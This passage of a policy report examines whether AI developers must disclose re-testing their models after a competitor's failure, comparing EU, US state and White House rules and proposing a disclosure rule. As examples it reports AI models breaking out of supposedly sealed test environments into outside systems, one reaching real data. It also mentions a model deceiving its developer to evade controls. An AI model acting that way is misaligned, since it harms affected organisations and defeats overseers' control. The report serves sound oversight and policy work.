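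A range would also have remained correct. Of eight developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral), three had acknowledged an incident in Irregular's tests by 10 August, so the share affected was between 38% and 100%. Google's confirmation later raised the lower bound to 50%. Someone who had counted silence as "not affected" in August would have reported 38%, which was too low. Anyone who knew which of the eight had used Irregular could have lowered the upper bound, but Irregular was not discussing its customers.

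Under the rules, however, Google's August entry would have been identical to Amazon's or Mistral's, so a customer choosing between them would have had no reason to be more careful with Gemini. Asking directly might have helped, even if the only result was a dated refusal in place of an empty cell.

One case is also a poor basis for judging how often silence hides an incident, because researchers can check only the silences that someone later breaks. Suppose 20 developers are silent and 4 of them are concealing an incident. Reporters uncover 2 of the 4, and nobody writes about the 16 with nothing to hide. Both of the silences that researchers could check would then have hidden an incident, although the true share is one in five. Google's case also became public through a newspaper report.

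A fairer check would start with the silent developers. A researcher could write down, on a fixed date, the probability that each one had re-tested, then pick some at random and send them all the same question on the same day. The answers would depend less on which stories reporters had found. Some developers would refuse to answer or ignore the question, and the researcher would still have to report a range for them.

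## What existing laws and codes make visible

AI developers take less risk in ignoring a researcher's questions than a regulator's. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them for failing to answer its questions properly, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced models. Whether any of these rules would reveal a re-test depends on whether a developer must reassess its own model after another developer's failure, whether it must record the result, and who may read that record. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer may have to assess and document a great deal that outsiders never see.

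### When a competitor's failure counts in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*. These are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, and most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out what signatories must do about these risks.

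Before launch, a signatory gives the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers, a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". Examples of such grounds include serious incidents or near misses "involving the model or a similar model". The glossary defines a similar model as one the signatory assumes has materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and access it has). The definition isn't limited to the signatory's own models, so a competitor's failure can be grounds for an update even though the measure doesn't mention competitors.

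Under Measure 1.2, a signatory in this position must redo the full risk assessment, including testing the model, except for any parts of the earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". The code also doesn't require it to recreate the competitor's failure. A developer could therefore comply by reviewing its old test results and explaining why they still hold.

The failure also has to be serious enough. A near miss is a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. The Hugging Face breach would very probably qualify, since signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 probably would not have qualified, unless it had seriously harmed someone's health. It might still have fallen under a separate requirement that signatories update a Model Report after developments that suggest their risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

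Similarity is harder to settle. B would need to re-test to find out whether its model shares the propensities of A's, but it is obliged to re-test only if it already assumes that the models are similar. A developer that wanted to avoid re-testing could say that it knew too little about the competitor's model to call it similar.

Signatories must also update the Model Reports of their most capable models every six months, unless a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have stayed the same. A developer that has not changed its model can usually skip these updates, but it must still respond to an incident in a similar model.

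### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

An updated Model Report would contain most of the information needed for a complete public trace. The signatory must include a changelog with the date, a version number, and how and why it updated the report, so the competitor's failure ought to appear as the reason. It must also describe the model versions, its methods, all relevant test results and its safeguards, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Samwald and colleagues do not list the number of runs as a separate requirement, though a proper description of the test would include it. The AI Office receives the update within five business days of the signatory's final approval, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The only deadline for finishing the update is "a reasonable amount of time".

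The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports and updates only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information, and the summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. A developer could report in its summary that it had reassessed the March model without disclosing what prompted the reassessment or how many runs it did.

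Commitment 9 of the code covers serious incidents involving a signatory's own model. The signatory must file its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. The code does not require signatories to publish them, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect them. Google could therefore have reported promptly to the AI Office even though it was publicly silent about Gemini for seven weeks. Google said it had notified authorities, but it is not established whether the AI Office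 was among them.

Two other provisions could matter more to a researcher. For at least ten years after a model's launch, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the tests they run under the code, and they must give them to the AI Office if it asks. A record of a re-test could therefore still exist years after the failure that prompted it.

Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as no riskier than one they have already assessed. A developer normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could use this access to test a released model for a failure found in a competitor's model, then publish the result. This is probably the best chance under the code of learning publicly whether the model has the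 same failure, though it would not show what the developer itself had done.

### The Commission's questions

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal information requests later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, which must be slightly late, because Borak (2026) had reported them on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The two also differ on who was asked about safety. Mondaq describes safety requests to developers the Commission didn't name, and separate requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies. Borak reports a spokesman as saying that the 30-odd companies had been asked about safety as well.

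Mondaq calls the requests legally binding. A developer that ignores one, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. That threat makes the answers more credible. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission asked about safety measures, outside testing and the monitoring of released models, but she did not mention any question about checks after a competitor's failure.

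In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests. These may have been new requests, or the press may have learned which two companies had received the August ones, since Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists the same subjects as in August. The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices. An answer to the last question could reveal a re-test, but the question concerns each company's own incidents, as most of the American inquiries did.

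According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen also said that the companies had reported incidents to the Commission, but that it lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. Although the Commission has a legal right to incident reports, the ones it holds are probably incomplete too.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Most of this dispute does not apply to re-tests of a model already on sale, although B might still argue that A's failure during a test was not a "serious incident".

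The Commission can also test a model itself. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand access to the model, including its weights, and make the developer switch off any logging of what the Commission does with them. Outsiders would have trouble following such a case. Only a developer facing preliminary findings can ask to see the file, and the Commission may not disclose business secrets from it. The Commission also prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues", where a developer could describe a re-test without the public learning of it. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) still described the Commission as questioning OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November.

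### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework* for managing catastrophic risks. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. They must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. These duties all depend on what a developer does to its own models or policies. A competitor's failure doesn't trigger them, so a developer doesn't have to update the transparency report for an existing model after one.

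A developer could bind itself by promising in its framework to re-test after a competitor's serious failure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and implement their frameworks, so California's attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer broke that promise. The developer could also delete the promise, but it would have to publish a justification. Zhu's study of framework revisions is a good reason to compare the old and new versions of the framework instead of relying on that justification.

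Developers also report *critical safety incidents* to California's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law exempts both from public-records requests, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). From 2027 the Office must publish anonymised annual summaries of the incidents. These may show that a type of failure is becoming more common, but not which developers had checked for it.

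New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 brought it much closer to California's law. The main difference for incidents is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, says a report must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. None of this would help another developer reproduce the fault. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the department may require more.

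Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, resembles the other two laws but adds an annual independent audit for developers above the same revenue threshold. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report (DLA Piper, 2026). It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, with only a high-level summary going to the attorney general, but legislators dropped the requirement before passing the bill.

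The Illinois audit is promising because an outside party will examine the developer's internal records and the public will see part of the result. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a compliance audit, so the auditor has no particular reason to ask about re-tests unless the developer committed to them in its framework.

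### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, to a federal authority or to certain colleagues, such as those with the power to investigate the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. Illinois's law also creates confidential reporting channels and protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the EU code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that developers do not retaliate against people who inform the authorities.

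These protections make it safer to tell an official that a company has hidden a bad result. They add much less to the public record, because SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists and exempts employees' reports from public-records requests. It also wouldn't protect an employee who revealed a clean re-test, since a clean result is not evidence of a danger or a violation.

### The White House accord

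On 29 September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the arrangement. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* includes a promise to make sure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A developer that took this promise seriously would have good reason to re-test its own models after a competitor's model hacked or accessed a system in this way, but the quoted text doesn't call for re-testing.

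The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to publish them. The accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so even published reports would be hard to compare. The companies agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to share the details needed for a re-test, though probably in private. A federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

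### The instruments compared

The table covers SB 53 as California enacted it in 2025, the RAISE Act as amended in March 2026, and SB 315 as signed in July 2026. "None found" means that the law firms' accounts describe no such trigger.

| Instrument | Does another developer's failure trigger a re-assessment? | Must the developer write down the result? | Who may read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, if a serious incident or near miss in a "similar model" undermines the developer's own risk assessment | Yes, in an updated Model Report | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
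| Commission information requests | No, but the Commission can ask about one | Yes, if the question covers it | The Commission |
| California SB 53 | No | Only in reports that other events trigger | The public for transparency reports; the state for incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | None found | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | None found | As in California, plus an annual audit from 2028 | The public for a summary and redacted copy of the audit |
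| White House accord | Not in the quoted text | Auditors and internal teams report to a board committee | The board committee |

### A re-test that finds nothing

Suppose A's model breaks out of a test and into another company's systems. B has signed the EU code and the White House accord, and all three state laws apply to it. B runs its March model 500 times in a copy of A's test, and the model never breaks out.

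Under the EU code, whether B has to report a clean test result to the AI Office can depend on when B runs the test. If B first decides that A's failure has undermined its justification for the March model, it must send the AI Office an updated Model Report that includes the result. If B runs the test before deciding, it can reasonably conclude from the clean result that the justification still holds and no update is due. The result would then appear only in B's own documentation, which the AI Office would have to know to request. Both approaches seem consistent with the text, and testing first involves less paperwork.

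Even in the first case, the public would see at most a summary, and B could leave the test out of it. A researcher who found no mention of a test would therefore learn very little about whether B ran one.

The American instruments would add almost nothing. B has not launched or modified a model, changed its framework or had an incident, so the state laws do not require it to publish or report anything. From 2028, an Illinois auditor might mention the test if B's framework had promised it. B's board committee might be told about the test under the accord. None of the instruments guarantees a record that a researcher could read.

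### A fault found without harm

Now suppose that the March model breaks out in 40 of the 500 runs, all inside a sealed simulation, so nobody is harmed. B can no longer plausibly claim that its old justification holds. Under the EU code, it must do a full assessment and update the Model Report, and if it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. The result could also affect B's other models. If B skipped parts of their assessments because they were no riskier than the March model, and that model no longer counts as a safe reference, B has six months to find another reference model or do the skipped work.

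The AI Office would therefore learn of the fault. The case for a public summary is also stronger, because customers can take precautions only if they know about the problem. But B first decides what is necessary to publish, and it might disclose only that it had strengthened its safeguards against misuse of network access.

B would probably not have to file an incident report. No serious incident occurred, and a break-out inside a sealed simulation probably does not count even as a near miss, since it could not have reached anyone. Signatories also report near misses mainly as background to a serious incident. SB 53, as enacted, defines critical safety incidents narrowly too. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but not in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

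In the United States, B's choice of remedy could affect the public record more than the fault itself. If B retrains the March model and the change is substantial, it must publish a transparency report with the new version. If B only adds a filter or a confirmation step, it can probably argue that it has not substantially modified the model and leave the old report in place. If B does nothing, it does not have to publish a new transparency report.

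In that last case, the law would protect an employee who believed the fault posed a catastrophic risk and took the test log to California's attorney general. The employee's report would be exempt from public-records requests, but if the attorney general sued, the log might become public in court, perhaps years after B ran the test.

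## What a disclosure rule would have to require

No current AI law makes every large developer state publicly whether it checked its own models after a competitor's failure. Regulators in other industries have asked every firm that kind of question at once, as the US nuclear regulator did in 2002 and European medicines regulators did from 2018. Their experience suggests what a rule for AI would need and how companies could get around it.

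### The damaged reactor at Davis-Besse

A pressurised-water reactor holds its fuel in a steel vessel with a domed lid, called the head. Operators raise and lower the control rods through nozzles in the head. In early 2001 inspectors found dangerous cracks in nozzles at the Oconee plant. That August the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of all pressurised-water reactors how susceptible their nozzles were and what they had done to look for cracks. Any operator that did not plan to inspect by the end of the year had to justify running its reactor past that date.

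The company running the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio replied with five letters. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), it persuaded the NRC that its past inspections were good enough for the plant to run until a shutdown already planned for early 2002. When workers finally inspected the head because of cracks at another plant, they found cracked nozzles and a different, worse problem beside one of them, a cavity the size of a pineapple. Leaking coolant had corroded the steel until only a lining 3/8 of an inch thick held back the pressure, and the lining had begun to bulge.

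Workers uncovered the cavity on 7 March 2002. Eleven days later, before anyone had established the cause, the NRC (2002) issued Bulletin 2002-01. Travers (2002), the agency's executive director for operations, wrote that its lawyers had no objection, and the agency saved time by skipping the usual invitation for public comment. The day after issuing the bulletin, the NRC (2002) announced that it had sent it to all 69 pressurised-water reactors for action, and to reactors of another design for information only.

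Operators had 15 days to describe their inspections, judge whether these would have revealed damage like that at Davis-Besse, report any deposits or corrosion they had already found, and conclude whether the plant met the rules. An operator that could not reach that conclusion had to explain its plans for shutting down. One that could not answer in time had seven days to say so. If a plant's reactor head had never had a complete bare-metal inspection, the operator had to disclose that. Operators also had to report the results of the next inspection within 30 days of restarting the reactor. They answered under oath, and the NRC estimated that each response would take 135 hours.

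Much of this became public. The NRC's *Bulletin 2002-01 Plant Specific Information* lists responses and follow-up calls for each plant, including a request from Palo Verde to withhold some information. In its published review of the first answers, the NRC reported that every plant except Davis-Besse had replied and that none appeared to have similar damage. It listed 19 reactors for further questions, seven of them as high priority, and had no concerns about the other 49. The NRC based the ranking on how easily a reviewer could justify continued operation from the answer, so a high priority did not mean it had found a reactor to be dangerous.

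Operators' reassuring answers were only as reliable as their inspections. In a later bulletin, the NRC (2003) said that many operators inspected the bottom of the vessel without removing the insulation and might miss small leaks. In April 2003, staff at a Texas reactor found residue around two of the 58 openings there, about 150 milligrams at one and 3 at the other. The NRC concluded that inspections at many other plants would probably have missed it. The agency had already gone beyond asking questions in February 2003, when it ordered specific inspections of the upper head.

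An answer could also be false. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran Davis-Besse, admitted in 2006 that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC in response to the 2001 questions. The false answers had delayed the inspection that revealed the cavity. The company agreed to pay $28 million, including $4.3 million for community projects. The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reports that the previous record for a US nuclear fine was a $5.45 million penalty against the same company.

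### The impurity in valsartan

In June 2018 a manufacturer told European regulators that its valsartan, a heart medicine, contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen from a family of chemicals called nitrosamines. The regulators began a review of all valsartan medicines on 5 July. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025), they asked for test data on four related medicines because manufacturers made them using the same type of reaction. Some batches of these medicines also contained NDMA, and in September 2018 regulators expanded the review to cover all four.

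A year later, regulators extended the search to every human medicine with a chemically synthesised active ingredient. The European Medicines Agency's original instructions, *Information on nitrosamines for marketing authorisation holders* (2019), gave licence holders six months to assess the risk for each product and tell the authorities when they had finished. If they found a risk, they had to test the product, and they had three years from the announcement to complete the tests and apply for any licence changes. If a test confirmed a nitrosamine, they had to report it immediately, whatever the amount.

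Licence holders remained responsible even when the problem began with a supplier. Contamination could come from solvents that outside firms had recycled for several customers, so a manufacturer whose own process could not produce nitrosamines might not realise it was at risk. The four AI developers that used Irregular's test environments were in a similar position.

Germany's medicines regulator, BfArM, gave companies until 31 March 2021 to finish the first step, a year longer than originally planned, according to its *Information for marketing authorisation holders*. The deadline for the final changes to chemical medicines was pushed back to October 2023, partly because sensitive enough tests were hard to develop.

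The public learned less than it had about the reactors. Regulators published safety limits, guidance and the conclusions of their reviews. In 2020 they also suspended every medicine containing ranitidine, a drug that can form NDMA as it degrades. But companies only had to keep their risk assessments on file and supply them on request. The European Medicines Agency later said compliance with the first step was high but gave no figure.

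### The parts of a rule for AI

A rule for AI could combine the speed and openness of the nuclear bulletins with the medicines regulators' attention to shared causes. It would need eight parts.

| Part | Gap in the evidence that it closes |
|---|---|
| A regulator declares the triggering event | Outsiders can't tell whether a developer was responding to the peer failure |
| Every developer above a set size must answer | Most inquiries question only companies that have already admitted a failure |
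| A deadline | Nobody knows how long a developer can stay silent before it means something |
| An answer even if there was no test or no finding | Silence looks the same after no test, a clean test and a bad result |
| Minimum contents | Announcements leave out versions, methods and the number of runs |
| A confidential annex | Developers may withhold a whole result to protect a few sensitive details |
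| Independent checking | Outsiders can't verify a claim about a private test |
| A penalty for false answers | A vague assurance costs a company almost nothing |

#### Who declares the event, and who answers

Under the EU's code of practice, each developer judges for itself whether a competitor's failure involved a "similar model". A regulator could make that judgement once for everyone. It could do so before knowing the root cause, as the NRC did, but it would have to describe the failure in enough detail for other developers to reproduce it, including the task, tools and permissions. In the EU, the AI Office is the obvious candidate. In the United States, no agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, so legislators would probably have to create this power.

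The question should be worded to cover any access to outside systems from a supposedly closed test, as Anthropic's review did, not only the route OpenAI's models took. The medicines regulators made a similar choice when they focused on the chemical reaction rather than the name of the drug.

A disclosure rule should require answers from all large developers, whether or not anyone suspects them. MeriTalk reports that on 30 July a coalition of AI policy groups asked the US government to work with independent auditors to investigate OpenAI's breach. An investigation of OpenAI alone could easily have missed Google's three breaches. The rule should also cover test suppliers, because one of them, Irregular, knew about incidents at four developers when the public knew about fewer.

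#### Deadlines and empty results

Two deadlines would work better than one. A developer could report what it had done and what it planned to do within 15 days of the declaration, and its results within 60 days. If a regulator had acted as quickly as the NRC did in 2002, it would have declared an event on 1 August 2026 and received the first answers by 16 August. Google's answer would have been due about a month before the Wall Street Journal's report.

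Early answers will sometimes be wrong, so developers should also have to correct them. Anthropic, for example, would have had to correct its July count, which missed one incident. The European Medicines Agency similarly expects companies to revisit their risk assessments when new information appears.

A disclosure rule should accept "We have not tested, for these reasons" as an answer. In a second bulletin in August 2002, the NRC (2002) let operators decline to provide the requested information if they wrote within 15 days to propose and justify an alternative. Requiring an answer rather than a re-test makes the rule cheaper and easier to defend, and the regulator can still order tests later if the answers are unconvincing. Once every developer has to answer, a missing answer will also be much more informative than silence is now.

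#### Contents and the annex

A disclosure rule would have to require at least the seven items in a complete public trace (event, dates, versions, method, runs, result and action). The nuclear follow-up is a reason to add an eighth item, a statement of what the check could have missed. For a re-test, this can be estimated roughly from the number of runs. If 500 independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. For a search of old records, the developer could plant transcripts of known incidents among the others and report how many the search found.

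The annex would hold the exact prompts, details of vulnerabilities and the names of affected organisations, and the regulator would see all of it. The public version should list each item withheld and the reason, so that readers can tell a short answer from a heavily edited one.

#### Checking and penalties

A regulator could check a random sample of answers. If it picked two of eight developers each time, without warning, each developer would face a 25% chance of an inspector reading its run logs and repeating some of its tests. Paperwork alone may not be enough. Prosecutors alleged that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had received photographs of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant with captions that made conditions for inspection look better than they were.

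The size of the penalty depends on that 25%. The Department of Justice said that FirstEnergy's financial penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by misleading the NRC. Suppose a false answer lets an AI developer earn $100 million from a faulty model that it would otherwise have withdrawn. If inspectors catch a lie whenever they check, and nobody else catches any, a $100 million penalty has an expected cost of only $25 million, so the penalty would have to exceed $400 million to make lying unprofitable. Requiring a senior executive to sign under oath would help, because a fine on the company might not worry the person who approves the answer. The penalty should apply only to false answers, since a developer that admits it found a fault, or that it never looked, has complied with the rule.

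### What existing proposals would add

The itemised list of changes Zhu wants the law to require would show researchers if a developer had dropped a promise to re-test after incidents. Developers might still accidentally omit changes because, as Zhu notes, the people who write a changelog know mainly about the changes they intended. The list also wouldn't reveal a re-test that found nothing, because a clean result gives the developer no reason to change its framework.

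Audits would help establish whether developers' answers are true, which is the hardest problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts examine developers' private records and verify their safety claims. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced models. The second relies less on what the company tells the auditor, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they say that neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A regulator relying on audits today would therefore still need penalties for lying.

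Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them no longer holds. A competitor's failure could cause a lapse. Suppose an auditor found that a developer's tests were sealed, on the assumption that its supplier had configured them properly. News of a breach at another of the supplier's customers would undermine that finding, even if nothing had changed at the audited company. Brundage and colleagues propose reviews after serious incidents, though the summary of their plan does not specify incidents at other companies. A disclosure rule could make a declared event one of the triggers for review.

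Coordinated reporting would get information to developers sooner. One report of a flaw to a shared centre could reach every developer whose models might have it, replacing the separate notifications that Longpre and colleagues described. This would make re-tests easier to run, and the centre's records would show who had received the details and when. The records would not show whether a developer had re-tested, so the public would still need the developer to disclose that.

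A common label for each failure would make answers easier to find. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose an AI Safety Hazard ID, modelled on the identifiers that software companies use for security vulnerabilities. They intend it mainly for communicating flaws that a developer has fixed. If a regulator assigned the ID when it declared an event, developers whose tests found no flaw could cite it too, and a researcher could find every answer with one search.

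### A model answer

Anthropic's July 2026 review is the best available test case for such a form. The table shows the form completed using only what Anthropic published on 30 July.

| Field | Answer | Supplied by the post? |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July | Yes |
| Type of check | Retrospective review of cybersecurity test runs | Yes |
| Re-test of released models | None described | No; it doesn't say whether there was one |
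| Dates | Began 23 July; identified all three incidents by 24 July | Yes |
| Period covered by the records | Unknown; the earliest incidents found date from April | No |
| Model versions | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Partly; it names only the models in the incidents |
| Test conditions | Models had their safety training, but not the filters and monitoring used in public products | Yes |
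| Method | Looked for internet access from tests that should have been sealed | Partly; it doesn't explain how Anthropic searched the transcripts |
| Number of runs | 141,006 | Yes |
| Result | Three incidents in six runs; in the most serious, Claude reached several hundred rows of real data | Yes |
| What the check could have missed | Unknown | No |
| Action taken | Stopped cybersecurity tests, contacted those affected, planned more monitoring | Yes |
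| Exposure of customers | Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour | Partly; it gives no test result |
| Independent check | METR review under discussion | Partly |
| Material withheld | Most transcripts of the incidents, to protect the affected organisations | Yes |
| Signature under oath | None | No |

Although no law required it to fill in such a form, Anthropic supplied eight of the 16 fields in full and four in part. It also added a dated correction on 3 August after getting the name of an OpenAI test wrong.

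The most important missing details were about the search. If readers had known in July that an AI agent had chosen the transcripts and that nobody had measured how many it missed, they would have had good reason to treat three incidents as a minimum. Publishing those two facts would hardly have helped an attacker.

### Objections

#### Publishing weaknesses helps attackers

An attacker who reads that a model shares a competitor's fault knows where to try next. The annex removes part of this risk, because the public version can give a failure rate without the prompts that cause the failures. Anthropic published its run count and results but withheld most of the transcripts.

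If only developers with unfixed faults may postpone their answers, attackers can identify those developers by their postponements. The regulator could avoid this by publishing every answer on the same day, after enough time for most repairs. But some faults take much longer to fix, and a developer can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Delay works least well in those cases, because the regulator would have to choose between warning customers and keeping the faults from attackers.

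#### Admissions invite lawsuits and discourage looking

At present, a company that doesn't test its model for a failure found in another developer's model has nothing to admit. The rule would require it to state publicly that it had not tested, so skipping the test would no longer protect it. Legislators could also bar plaintiffs from using a company's disclosure as an admission of liability, while still letting them prove fault in other ways.

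Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" to protect good-faith research and auditing. Extending that protection to developers' own admissions would be a bigger step, and could make it harder for people harmed by a model to win compensation. It also wouldn't stop a company from running a small test that was unlikely to find anything. Disclosing the number of runs would expose a test with too few, but a company could also choose easy prompts. Only an expert checker would be likely to notice that, and a checker who sampled two answers in eight would miss most cases.

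#### Too many triggers produce empty forms

If regulators declared an event every week, developers would soon submit the same paragraph each time. The paperwork for a single event is manageable. At the NRC's estimate of 135 hours per response, eight developers would spend a total of 1,080 hours, not counting any tests. Fifty events a year would take 54,000 hours, or roughly 30 full-time staff, and most of that time would probably go to reporting that nothing had changed.

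The regulator could reserve declarations for failures that caused serious harm, or nearly did, and whose cause is plausibly present in other developers' systems. It could also accept a one-line answer from a developer that doesn't offer the affected kind of product. However, a high threshold would exclude slower problems such as GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, which affected many people without an obvious disaster. Regulators also tend to be blamed more for failing to issue a warning than for issuing an unnecessary one, so they would be tempted to lower the threshold over time.

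#### Small developers bear the cost

Doing 135 hours of work would burden a company with 20 employees far more than it would burden Google, so this rule could use the same $500 million revenue threshold as the state laws. Smaller developers could receive the declaration for information only, as operators of the other type of reactor did in 2002.

That comparison is not quite fair, because the NRC divided reactors by design, not by the size of their owners. The medicines regulators asked every licence holder to check, since a contaminated tablet is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. A small developer can release a widely used model, or build one on a larger developer's faulty model. Exempting small developers would save money but leave their customers as uninformed as they are now. A threshold based on the number of users would be fairer to customers, though harder to measure.

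#### Sharing among rivals raises competition-law questions

Competition authorities are wary of rivals who exchange private information, especially about prices or future products. Under the rule, developers would send their answers to the regulator, and the public part would reach everyone at the same time. The form would cover the safety of models already in use, so developers would not need to report prices or launch dates.

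The nuclear industry also gathered information jointly. The day after the NRC issued its first Davis-Besse bulletin, an industry group sent the agency preliminary answers from its survey of plants. The NRC lists this submission among its published correspondence. The precedent is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that AI developers could do the same under today's competition laws, which differ between countries.

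The reply doesn't cover the days before a declaration, when developers may most want to talk to each other directly. A useful technical conversation about a failure could easily turn to an unreleased model, or to whether both companies should delay a launch. Sending the details through the regulator would reduce that risk, but engineers trying to contain a fault would have to wait for the regulator to pass the details on.
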